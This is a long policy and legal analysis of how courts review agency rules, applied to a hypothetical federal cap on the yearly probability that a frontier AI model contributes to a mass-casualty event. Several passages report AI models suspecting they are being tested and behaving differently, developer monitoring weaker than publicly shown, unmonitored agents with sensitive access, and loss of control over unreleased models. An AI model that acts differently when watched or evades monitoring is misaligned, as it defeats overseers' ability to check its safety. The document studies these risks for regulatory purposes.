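Two courts read largely the same Pentagon memo about Anthropic and reached opposite results. An agency's chances of defending a risk limit may likewise depend partly on which judges it draws. Legal scholars who have counted cases find that agencies usually win, but that their win rates vary a lot with the court, the period and the kind of decision.

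### How often agencies win

Miles and Sunstein (2008), in *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, studied appeals court rulings from 1996 to 2006 on decisions by the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board, which settles disputes between employers and unions. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents were far more likely to vote against conservative agency decisions than liberal ones, and Republican appointees did the reverse. Sunstein and Miles (2009), in *Depoliticizing Administrative Law*, added that the pattern was strongest when presidents of one party had appointed all three judges on a panel. They thought the results might justify softening hard look review, though they did not find that politics dominated the votes.

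The agencies won 64 percent of these cases. Gersen and Vermeule (2016), in *Thin Rationality Review*, call that figure somewhat misleading because 554 of the 653 cases came from the labor board. The EPA won nearly 80 percent of its cases. The finding about party is more reliable than either percentage because appeals courts mostly assign judges to panels at random, so appointees of both parties hear similar cases.

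Gersen and Vermeule also counted 64 Supreme Court decisions, from the term of *State Farm* until they wrote, on challenges that called an agency's action arbitrary. The agency lost five on that ground alone and three more partly on that ground and partly because it had misread its statute, a loss rate of 8 to 13 percent. But the Court picks its cases, and the government picks which defeats to appeal. The count leaves out *Business Roundtable*, the best-known defeat of a cost-benefit analysis, because the SEC never asked the Court to review it. It also leaves out the census and DACA decisions, which came later.

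*Judicial Review of Agency Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Cecot and Viscusi 2015) has the best count of court rulings on cost-benefit analysis, with 38 appeals court decisions that reviewed one. The judges accepted the analysis in full in almost 60 percent of the cases and criticized at least part of it in about 40 percent. The 40 percent rate can't be assumed to hold for all analyses, because opponents presumably challenged the ones that looked weakest. Executive agencies issue about 30 rules a year with some analysis of this kind, and the cases span nearly three decades, so courts faulted only a small share of all such analyses.

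*Tired of Winning* (Davis Noll, 2021) followed 278 challenges to policies of the first Trump administration and found that the administration won 23 percent, against about 70 percent in studies of earlier periods. Agencies lost most often because they had acted outside their statutes, but also because they had skipped notice and comment or ignored the benefits that a repeal would give up. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the study left out routine disputes and included cases in which the agency gave up after someone sued. Still, the administration did much worse than the historical norm, even with judges appointed by Republicans. For the second term, Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) listed 68 cases with findings of arbitrary conduct by November 2025, but it did not count the government's wins and so gives no win rate.

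The largest study, Stiglitz's *Deference Realities* (2026), covers cases about how agencies read statutes, not whether they acted arbitrarily. It used language models to sort about 500,000 published decisions. Over a century, agencies won 58 percent of the relevant cases in the appeals courts and 50 percent in the Supreme Court. They did not consistently win more after the Supreme Court told judges to defer more. *How Courts Reviewed FDA Action Before Chevron* (Orr, Trinh and Yin, 2026) likewise found that the Food and Drug Administration won as often before *Chevron* as after it.

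One possible explanation is that agencies adapt to the courts. Suppose an agency plans 100 rules, 20 of them poorly supported. If judges are lenient, it issues all 100 and loses 10 in court. If judges are strict, it drops the 20 weak rules and loses 8 of the other 80. It wins 90 percent of the time either way, but under strict review it never issues a fifth of the rules it planned. So a high win rate can't prove that review is lenient.

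A company with enough at stake may sue even if it will probably lose. If compliance would cost it $100 million, it could sensibly spend up to $1 million on a lawsuit with a 1 in 100 chance of success. Whatever the averages are, an agency that limits AI risk should therefore assume that someone will sue.

### What happens to a rule that fails

Courts have three main ways to interfere with a rule:

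| Order | What happens to the limit | What the court considers |
|---|---|---|
| Vacatur | The court cancels it, and any earlier limit usually returns | How serious the flaw is, and how disruptive cancellation would be |
| Return without vacatur | It stays in force while the agency repairs its reasoning | The same two factors |
| Stay | Companies need not comply until the court decides the case | The challengers' chance of winning, the harm to each side, and the public interest |

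The two factors in the first rows come from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a 1993 D.C. Circuit case. The Commission charged its licensees annual fees but exempted nonprofit universities, partly because they could not easily pass the cost on to customers. A uranium processor said it couldn't either. The court found the Commission's answer inadequate but left the fees in place, because the Commission might well be able to justify them and canceling them would have forced it to refund money it probably could not collect again.

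An AI agency would have a good argument for the same treatment if its only mistake was failing to answer one comment. A court can restore a risk limit six months after canceling it, but if a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights in the meantime, no one can get them back. The argument is much weaker if the agency had no evidence that its limit reduced the risk, because the court would doubt that the limit should return.

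A stay can harm an agency as much as a final defeat, as it did the EPA in *Ohio v. EPA*. Without a stay, companies may win too late to benefit, as happened to the owners of many power plants in *Michigan v. EPA*.

Repairs can take years. Cecot and Viscusi's cases include a series about how long truck drivers may work. The D.C. Circuit faulted the federal truck safety agency in 2004 for ignoring the effect on drivers' health, and in 2007 for not disclosing the method behind its estimates. It upheld most of a later version in 2013. Some agencies simply give up. Kraus and Raso, in *Rational Boundaries for SEC Cost-Benefit Analysis*, reported after *Business Roundtable* that every challenge to the SEC's statutory economic analysis had succeeded and that the agency had never re-proposed any of the rules it lost. (Kraus had been a senior lawyer in the SEC's economics division.)

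### Vacatur after *Trump v. CASA*

In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA*, a case about birthright citizenship, that federal judges probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which stop the government from enforcing a policy against anyone, including people who never sued. Vacatur, a court's cancellation of a rule, has much the same effect because the rule no longer binds anyone. But courts base vacatur on the Administrative Procedure Act's instruction to "set aside" unlawful agency action, and the Court said in a footnote that it was not deciding what those words allow.

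The government has argued for several years that the words "set aside" in the Administrative Procedure Act allow courts to do less than judges assume. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025), the Biden administration's solicitor general told the Supreme Court in 2022 that a court may set a rule aside only for the parties before it. Chief Justice Roberts called this position "fairly radical".

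Lower courts have mostly continued as before. Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* (2026) reports a ruling that courts can still vacate or stay agency action for everyone. Sohoni (2026), in *In CASA You Missed It*, agrees that *CASA* left these remedies intact and accuses the Trump administration of exaggerating the decision's effect. But Bloomberg Government's *Top Court's Injunctions Ruling Moves Focus to Administrative Law* notes that several conservative justices have doubted whether "set aside" in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) means "cancel". Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur* reports that the administration asked the Supreme Court in October 2026 to settle the question.

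If the administration's view prevails and courts grant relief only to the parties that sued, a rule covering 100,000 small businesses could lose in court and still apply to nearly all of them, because most would never sue. An AI limit would benefit less, because it might cover only six developers, and once one had won, the other five would quickly sue too. The narrower remedy also makes little sense when a safety group sues because a limit is too loose, since a court can't tighten the limit on a developer's models for that group alone.

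### Which court hears the case

The Fifth Circuit normally vacates a rule that fails review, as it did with the SEC's buyback rule. The D.C. Circuit is more willing to send a rule back to the agency without vacating it. The difference is one of degree, since the Fifth Circuit also left the SEC's rules on short sales and share lending in force when it sent them back.

Congress decides how much choice challengers have over which court hears their case. Challenges to national rules under the Clean Air Act go to the D.C. Circuit. Many other statutes let a company file where it has its main office, and if challengers file in several circuits within ten days, a panel of judges picks one of those circuits at random. Each circuit gets one entry, however many petitions it has received. If a limit has a 50 percent chance of surviving in the circuit that developers prefer and an 80 percent chance in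 another, a safety group that files its own petition in the other circuit raises the limit's overall chance to 65 percent. A statute that names one court would end this contest, but the outcome could still depend on which three judges hear the case.

### Does strict review stop agencies from making rules?

Critics of hard look review say that it "ossifies" rulemaking, meaning that agencies spend years protecting each rule against lawsuits or stop writing rules at all. The classic evidence comes from NHTSA, the auto safety agency. *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, describes how NHTSA issued most of its important standards in its first years and then lost several cases. In 1972, for example, an appeals court rejected its passive restraint standard because the specifications for the crash-test dummy were not objective enough. NHTSA turned to recalls of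 defective cars, which it usually won in court because judges asked for much less evidence. But Mashaw and Harfst saw little sign that recalls made driving safer, whereas standards could improve every new car.

Jason and Susan Webb Yackee tested the broader claim with statistics. In a 2010 article on rules from many agencies, they found that agencies still issued many rules fairly quickly, and that procedural requirements were sometimes associated with faster completion. In 2012 they examined the Interior Department's rules from 1950 to 1990, a period that includes the rise of hard look review, and found only weak evidence of ossification. Pierce objected that much of Interior's rulemaking is routine, such as setting hunting seasons, while the theory concerns costly rules that powerful opponents will challenge.

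The two accounts are compatible. The Yackees have good evidence against the claim that courts have slowed rulemaking in general, but it can't include rules that agencies never proposed. Mashaw and Harfst described one agency in detail, and its retreat also had political causes, including public anger over the seatbelt interlock. The SEC's abandoned rules and the EPA's retreat from chemical bans after its asbestos defeat suggest that a severe loss deters an agency from trying the same thing again.

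The danger for an AI regulator is that, if it lost its first risk limit in court, it might fall back on orders against single models after something had gone wrong, which are the closest equivalent of a recall. Recalls work tolerably for faulty brakes because the first few crashes reveal the defect, but an order that comes after the harm is a poor way to prevent a catastrophe.

### The cases for lighter and stricter review

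Gersen and Vermeule want judges to ask only whether an agency acted for reasons, including reasons to stop looking for better reasons. An agency has limited staff, money and time, so it may be sensible to act on a rough estimate. Gersen and Vermeule think lawyers wrongly read *State Farm* as demanding ideal rationality. They add that an agency that cannot estimate probabilities need not assume the worst unless its statute requires it. Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron’s Redux*, also wants judges to review policy choices leniently, but to be strict about whether the agency had legal authority to act.

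Supporters of stricter review think judges are correcting real mistakes. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role*, Masur and Posner defend *Business Roundtable* and the asbestos decision, which they call the two most vilified cases in administrative law. They think both agencies' analyses were seriously defective and the courts were right to demand better. There is some evidence that the threat of review helps. A 2018 Mercatus Center paper found that agencies tend to produce better economic analysis, and to use it, when Congress names the factors to consider and lets courts check the quality. Bull and Ellig propose adding such a standard to the Administrative Procedure Act, with a duty to use the best available evidence. Pierce's concern for stable policy also favors strong review.

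AI makes this disagreement sharper because the technology can change while a case is in court. Suppose an agency requires extra safeguards for models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and the number of operations needed for a given ability halves every year. After a three-year lawsuit, a model trained with an eighth as many operations could do what worried the agency at the start, but the court would still be reviewing the original threshold on the original record.

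Under lighter review, the agency could issue a rough limit now and correct it next year without much fear of losing in court. But a new administration could loosen the limit just as easily, with equally weak evidence. Stricter review would better protect developers and the public against a badly chosen number. It would also encourage the agency to keep testing until its record was complete, and by then the models it had tested might no longer be in use.

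Judges can be strict about facts the agency could have found out and still not demand a precise probability for an event that has never happened. Demanding one would mostly reward whichever side benefits from delay.

### Drafting a rule that can survive a partial loss

The simplest way for an agency to limit how much of its rule a court cancels is to make the parts severable, so that the others stay in force if one is struck down. Courts ask whether the agency would have adopted the remaining parts alone and whether they would still work. *Ohio v. EPA* suggests that a clause merely declaring the parts severable may not be enough, so the agency should explain how each part works by itself. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, is useful even if a court rejects the agency's estimate of catastrophic risk.

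The agency can also adopt a fallback limit. For example, a rule that sets a maximum yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 could provide that 1 in 10,000 applies if a court rejects the stricter figure. The agency would have to take comments on both limits and show that the looser one is also worth its cost. The fallback helps only if the court objects to the level, because both limits rely on the same risk estimate and would be struck down if the court rejected it. Under a statute that forbids limits stricter than necessary, opponents will also cite the fallback as proof that the agency thought a looser limit was good enough, so the agency must explain what extra danger the fallback would leave.

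The agency could prepare an interim rule to apply if it loses in court. The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency issue a rule without first taking comments if it has "good cause", but courts read that exception narrowly, and an agency that had known of the danger for years would struggle to claim surprise. It would do better to propose the interim limit alongside the main rule and take comments on both. The interim limit needs its own evidence, because a court will not let the agency reissue a number the court has canceled just by calling it interim.

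Finally, the agency can write revision dates into the rule. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its national air quality standards every five years. An AI agency might need to review its limits every year, and sooner if tests show that a proxy such as computing power no longer tracks the risk. The old limit should stay in force until the agency replaces it, because a limit that expired would give opponents a reason to delay the revision. If a lawsuit is still running when new evidence arrives, the agency can adopt a new limit on a new record and defend that one.

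## A worked record for an AI catastrophic-risk threshold

American law already puts numbers on an AI catastrophe, but they measure its size and not its probability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It counts only single incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. In the text that Counsel Stack publishes, an AI model must also contribute to the harm in one of three ways:

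- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 also requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but gives no figure for that. A yearly chance of 1 in 100 would surely qualify and a chance of 1 in a billion probably would not, but lawyers could argue over almost any figure in between.

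SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Each developer chooses its own risk thresholds.

### Who could set a binding limit

New York and Illinois have followed California's model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that it gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls this authority broad. But according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the office may adopt rules "to implement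 the provisions" of the Act, and those provisions are mostly about disclosure. If the office capped the yearly probability of a catastrophe, it would have to persuade a New York court that the cap implements a duty to disclose. It could more easily make developers report their risk estimates in a standard form, and a later federal regulator could use those estimates.

The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, which sets no limit on acceptable risk. The audits begin in 2028, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million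 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

At the federal level, the White House accord and the testing process under the June 2026 executive order are voluntary, and an export control letter binds only one company. So no American body now has clear power to set a binding limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe.

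### The bills of 2026

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares with the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in a House committee. Targeted News Service reports that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow.

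The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks through notice and comment. Developers would still identify their own risk thresholds. The largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are "acceptable", meaning that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both.

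That standard could allow a very high risk. Suppose a model brings $1 billion in benefits a year and could contribute to a catastrophe that kills 1,000 people. At $13 million per life, close to what federal departments have used in recent years, the loss would be $13 billion. The benefits would exceed the expected loss as long as the yearly chance of the catastrophe stayed below 1 in 13. A model with a tenth of the benefits would have to stay below 1 in 130.

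An Under Secretary who wanted one cap for every model could argue that a cap is a minimum requirement. Developers would answer that the bill leaves the thresholds to them and defines "acceptable" by comparing risks with benefits. Since *Loper Bright*, judges must choose the best reading themselves, and the developers' reading looks better. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) also describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow".

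The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding. No other federal official could restrict a model on that ground. The bill would also bar states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, so New York's new office might have little left to do.

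Other proposals would give the government more control. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the American AI Security Act, introduced in September by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require developers to let the National Security Agency test powerful models before release. Three senators have been negotiating a separate bill that would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that this bill would let the government block the release of certain models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court, but that the senators had published no text. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might get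 the power to request proof that developers had taken reasonable steps. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

If Congress passes a duty of care without a numeric risk limit, an agency or a court will have to decide what counts as reasonable. A developer would want to know whether a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe satisfies the duty before it spends money on reducing that chance to 1 in 100,000.

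### Estimating the risk of one model

No single source of evidence gives the yearly probability that a model contributes to a mass killing, but a regulator could estimate it from three numbers: how many serious attackers try to use the model each year, how often they get past its safeguards, and how often the model's help then leads to mass deaths that would not otherwise have happened. With 2 attempts a year, a 5 percent chance of getting past the safeguards and a 1 percent chance that the help then leads to such deaths, the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000. With one attempt every two years, a 2 percent chance of getting past the safeguards and the same 1 percent chance of deaths, it is 1 in 10,000. Both sets of figures look plausible even though the results differ tenfold, which is a problem for the agency.

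**Capability tests** bear mainly on the second number. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. A regulator could have skilled testers make thousands of attempts and count the failures. An opponent would ask whether the testers resemble real attackers, who may have more time or less skill.

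A newer objection is that models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96 percent of cases in the Institute's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Suppose safeguards fail in 1 of 2,000 tests, but are three times as likely to fail when the model doesn't suspect a test. The true failure rate is then 3 in 2,000, three times the agency's estimate. The agency could look for such a gap by comparing test results with records of real use, and then correct its estimate.

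**Incident data** are of little use for estimating the risk of events this rare. Statisticians' rule of thumb for an event that has not yet happened is to divide 3 by the number of chances it has had, which gives an upper limit on its probability with 95 percent confidence. If 20 models ran for three years without a catastrophe, counting each model's year as one chance would give 60 chances and an upper limit of 1 in 20 per model each year. Showing that the risk was below 1 in 1,000 would take 150 years with 20 models running and no catastrophe.

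Near misses happen more often, but the law has to require companies to report them. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act would drop that condition, so its reports would be much more useful for estimating risk. But the Under Secretary's first public summary would not be due until January 2028, and it would contain only anonymized totals. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations complained that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models.

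**Expert estimates** can supply the first and third numbers, which tests can't measure. The agency should ask experts for each number separately, because a judge can more easily follow a dispute over the number of attackers than one over a final probability. It should also publish each expert's financial ties and say whether its conclusion would change without the highest and lowest answers. Otherwise, opponents will say the agency chose its experts to get the number it wanted.

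### Developers' reports and outside reviews

Developers know more about their models than anyone else, but they usually describe risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. That phrase could describe a chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000.

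Anthropic's 186-page August 2026 report covers three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a blog post, explains that Anthropic formalized its reasoning about misalignment and was less formal about the other two. This is a problem for a regulator whose limit covers mass killings, because biological weapons are among the most likely ways for a model to contribute to one. The report also disclosed things that had gone wrong, including an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

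METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports from outside. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in some places. METR (2026) also published two versions of its review of a section on automated research, the second to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. An agency that relied on such a review should put both versions in the record so that commenters can see what changed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

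In October 2026 METR reviewed the misalignment part of Anthropic's August report. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

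In court, developers would quote that review's best guess and safety groups its doubts. The agency could use the review as evidence that the risk depends on capabilities, and so may rise with the next model. But it would have to give its own reasons for converting "low" into 1 in 10,000. It would also have to address the withheld examples, because the D.C. Circuit has held that an agency may not rely on part of a study and hide the rest.

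### From a risk limit to a test

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compared two ways of deciding when a model is too dangerous. A risk threshold directly sets how much risk is too much, while a capability threshold sets what a model must not be able to do, at least without further safeguards. They considered risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so they advised companies to use them to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They thought regulators were the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, and that risk thresholds should arguably have a more direct role if risk estimates improve.

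Legislators have since set numbers for harm, computing power and revenue, but have let developers decide what probability of harm is acceptable. CSIS finds little support for making companies shut down models that exceed a risk threshold, an idea from SB 1047, an earlier California bill the governor vetoed in 2024. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the current laws' emphasis on disclosure because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That objection to detailed rules applies less to a limit on probability than to one on, say, computing power, because 1 in 100,000 means the same thing for next year's models. The tests behind the probability limit would still need regular revision.

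An agency can use the three-number estimate to turn a risk limit into a test. If a model faces 2 serious attempts a year and 1 percent of successful users go on to cause mass deaths, a limit of 1 in 100,000 means safeguards may fail in no more than 1 of every 2,000 attempts. By the rule of thumb, testers would have to make 6,000 attempts without a failure to show this. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would allow 1 failure in 200 attempts, and 600 attempts without a failure would be enough. These figures assume the attempts are independent. If the testers all use the same ten tricks, the agency learns little more from 6,000 attempts than from ten.

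### The rule and its arithmetic

Suppose Congress borrows SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and tells a new office in the Commerce Department to keep that risk at a reasonable level, taking costs into account. The Office adopts a rule that each covered model may have at most a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of contributing to an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The rule covers 20 models and costs $200 million a year.

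An event that kills exactly 1,000 people causes a loss of $13 billion. If each model's current risk is 1 in 1,000, the rule lowers it by 99 in 100,000. For 20 models, that prevents 0.0198 events a year on average, worth about $257 million. If the current risk is 1 in 10,000, the rule prevents 0.0018 events a year, worth about $23 million. Dividing the rule's cost by the loss and then by 20 gives the breakeven reduction for each model.

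| | If an event kills 1,000 | If an event kills 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit, current risk 1 in 1,000 | $257 million | $25.7 billion |
| Yearly benefit, current risk 1 in 10,000 | $23 million | $2.3 billion |
| Breakeven reduction per model | 7.7 in 10,000 | 7.7 in 1,000,000 |

If a catastrophe would kill 1,000 people, the rule's benefit exceeds its cost at the higher estimate of current risk, but at the lower estimate the cost is more than eight times the benefit. The first result also depends on the value assigned to each life. At $10 million per life instead of $13 million, the benefit falls from $257 million to $198 million, just below the cost. If a catastrophe would kill 100,000 people, the benefit far exceeds the cost at either estimate, so the experts' tenfold disagreement about probability no longer affects the result.

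The Office can't just choose the second column, since larger events are presumably rarer. It needs an estimate of how death tolls are distributed. Suppose the current risk is 1 in 10,000 and most events would kill 1,000 people, but some would kill 100,000. The rule breaks even if about 1 event in 13 would kill 100,000. Models of how disease spreads could help estimate that share, because scientists can study why a toxin released in one building and a contagious virus differ in scale, even without any AI incidents.

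The total also doesn't show that most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold reduction in risk. If a catastrophe would kill 1,000 people and the current risk is 1 in 1,000, a looser limit of 1 in 10,000 would bring $234 million of the $257 million benefit. Suppose each test attempt costs $1,000. Testing to the strict limit takes 6,000 attempts per model, or $120 million for all 20 models, and the remaining $80 million of the rule's cost goes to safeguards and staff. Testing to the looser limit would cost $12 million, so with the same spending on safeguards and staff, that rule would cost $92 million. Choosing the strict limit over the looser one would therefore add $108 million in costs and $23 million in benefits.

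### What the record must contain

The Office would need to settle the following points before signing the rule. The last column lists a decision it should consider for each.

| Part of the record | What the Office should explain | Decision to keep in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Which words in the statute allow a numeric cap, and whether they reach models that only a developer's staff use | *Loper Bright*: judges decide what a statute means |
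| Estimate | The formula, the source and range of each number, and any correction for models that suspect a test | *Gulf South*: a ban failed because complaint homes did not represent average homes |
| Level | Why 1 in 10,000 allows too much risk and 1 in 1,000,000 goes too far | *American Trucking* (2002): an agency needs no bright line if it explains its choice |
| Costs | Spending on tests, safeguards and delay, with the same number of models on both sides of the comparison | *Business Roundtable*: a rule failed partly because the SEC's assumptions were inconsistent |
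| Alternatives | A looser limit, access for vetted customers only, and a threshold based on computing power | *State Farm*: NHTSA had to explain why it rejected airbags |
| Comments | Answers to specific objections, including whether the rule still works if a court exempts some developers | *Ohio v. EPA*: one unanswered point led the Court to suspend a rule |

The Office also has to commit itself to central estimates. Suppose it settles on 2 serious attempts a year, a 2.5 percent chance of getting past the safeguards and a 1 percent chance of success after that. Its main finding could read like this:

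> The Office estimates that each covered model now has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of contributing to an event that kills at least 1,000 people, and that 1 in 20 such events would kill 100,000. On these figures, the rule prevents about 58 deaths a year, worth $758 million, at a cost of $200 million. If no event could kill more than 1,000 people, the benefit would be $127 million, and the Office would adopt a limit of 1 in 10,000 instead.

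Leaving out the last sentence would not stop opponents from doing the same calculation. Including it also gives a court the Office's own reasons for the looser limit. At 1,000 deaths per event, that limit would bring $104 million in benefits and $92 million in costs.

### The developers' strongest challenge

A company's lawyers would say that the Office has never observed the event it regulates. It multiplied three numbers, only one of which comes from tests, and then assumed that 1 event in 20 would be a hundred times worse than the rest. Without that assumption, the rule's costs exceed its benefits, as the Office admits. The lawyers would add that the current risk to any one person is small. On the Office's figures, AI catastrophes would kill about 60 people a year on average. Even if all of them were Americans, each American's yearly risk of dying this way would be about 2 in 10 million,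 less than half the risk allowed under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals for people living beside a reactor.

The Office has a good answer to the complaint that it lacks past cases. In *Ethyl* the D.C. Circuit allowed the EPA to act on suggestive evidence because danger depends on both the probability and the severity of harm, and in *Investment Company Institute* it held that agencies need not measure the immeasurable. In *Prometheus* the Supreme Court held that agencies have no general duty to commission their own studies. *Baltimore Gas* would help less because the uncertain assumption there played only a small part in licensing decisions.

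The severity assumption is easier to defend for the rule as a whole than for its strictest part. At a current risk of 1 in 2,000, the whole rule breaks even if only about 1 event in 170 would kill 100,000 people, a far smaller share than the Office assumed. But the step from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 is worth its $108 million only if about 1 event in 27 would be that large. If the true share is 1 in 40, the Office should have stopped at 1 in 10,000. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings*, the Fifth Circuit rejected an asbestos ban partly because some of its pieces cost tens of millions of dollars per life saved, so a court that read the decision would look at this step separately. If each event killed 1,000 people, the step would cost about $60 million per life saved.

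The comparison with reactors is weaker than it looks because Congress, in this example, told the Office to limit single incidents that harm many people at once, and an average over the whole population doesn't measure that risk. The D.C. Circuit also held in *City of Waukesha* that an agency may leave different limits at different levels of risk where the statute allows it. The Office should still mention the comparison in the rule, because developers are sure to raise it in their comments.

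### The strongest challenge that the limit is too lax

The organizations that signed the September letter want the government, not companies, to set binding safety standards. Groups like these might find the Office's standard too weak. To sue in federal court, they would first have to show that the rule injures their members, which is hard when the injury is a small increase in risk. If they could show this, they would have several good arguments.

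They could first point out that the rule doesn't limit the number of models. Twenty models at the limit have a combined yearly chance of about 1 in 5,000, and 500 would have a chance of about 1 in 200. They would then note that the statute defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while the rule ignores any event that kills fewer than 1,000. Finally, the rule allows the same probability for an event that kills 1,000 people as for one that kills 10 million.

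The Office does not have to aim for zero risk. The D.C. Circuit held in the vinyl chloride case that even "safe" does not mean free of risk, and the statute here requires only a reasonable level. The Office can deal with the growing number of models by promising to revise the limit once the rule covers, say, 40 of them. It could also cap the combined risk of all models, but it would then have to divide that risk among competing companies and explain the shares.

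The gap between 50 and 1,000 deaths is more dangerous for the Office. Congress has said that these events matter, so *State Farm* bars the Office from ignoring them entirely. An answer such as "the Office will consider smaller events later" might be enough if the Office gave a date and a reason. It would do better to set limits for several sizes of event at once:

| Deaths in the event | Maximum yearly chance per model | Average deaths per model each year |
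|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 or more | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.01 |

The averages count each event at the bottom of its range. This version would also address the objection about very large events. It openly weighs probability against damage, as the D.C. Circuit's 2012 decision on fuel pool fires requires. Anyone who thinks that 100,000 deaths at once are worse than 100,000 separate deaths can argue for a lower number in the last row.

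A model that exactly met the main limit could still exceed the stricter one in the last row. If 1 in 20 events would kill 100,000 people, the model would have a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of contributing to one of them, five times the limit in that row. No realistic number of tests could show that a model met the stricter limit. The Office might have to require particular safeguards instead, such as blocking all detailed help with contagious pathogens, and use the number only to explain why it chose them.

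Safety groups would also argue that a clean test result proves little because models detect when they are being tested. The Office can answer this only with evidence. If it published its correction and showed that the limit held even if safeguards failed three times as often in real use as in tests, a court would probably defer to its technical judgment. If it ignored the problem, it could not rely on that deference, especially since METR and the UK AI Security Institute had publicly questioned how much tests and monitoring reveal.

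### A limit on computing power instead

Because the probability is hard to estimate, the Office might prefer to regulate models by the computing power used to train them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that developers can measure computing power precisely and estimate it before training starts, so they know early whether a rule will cover them. But computing power is a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, models below the threshold can become as capable as earlier models above it.

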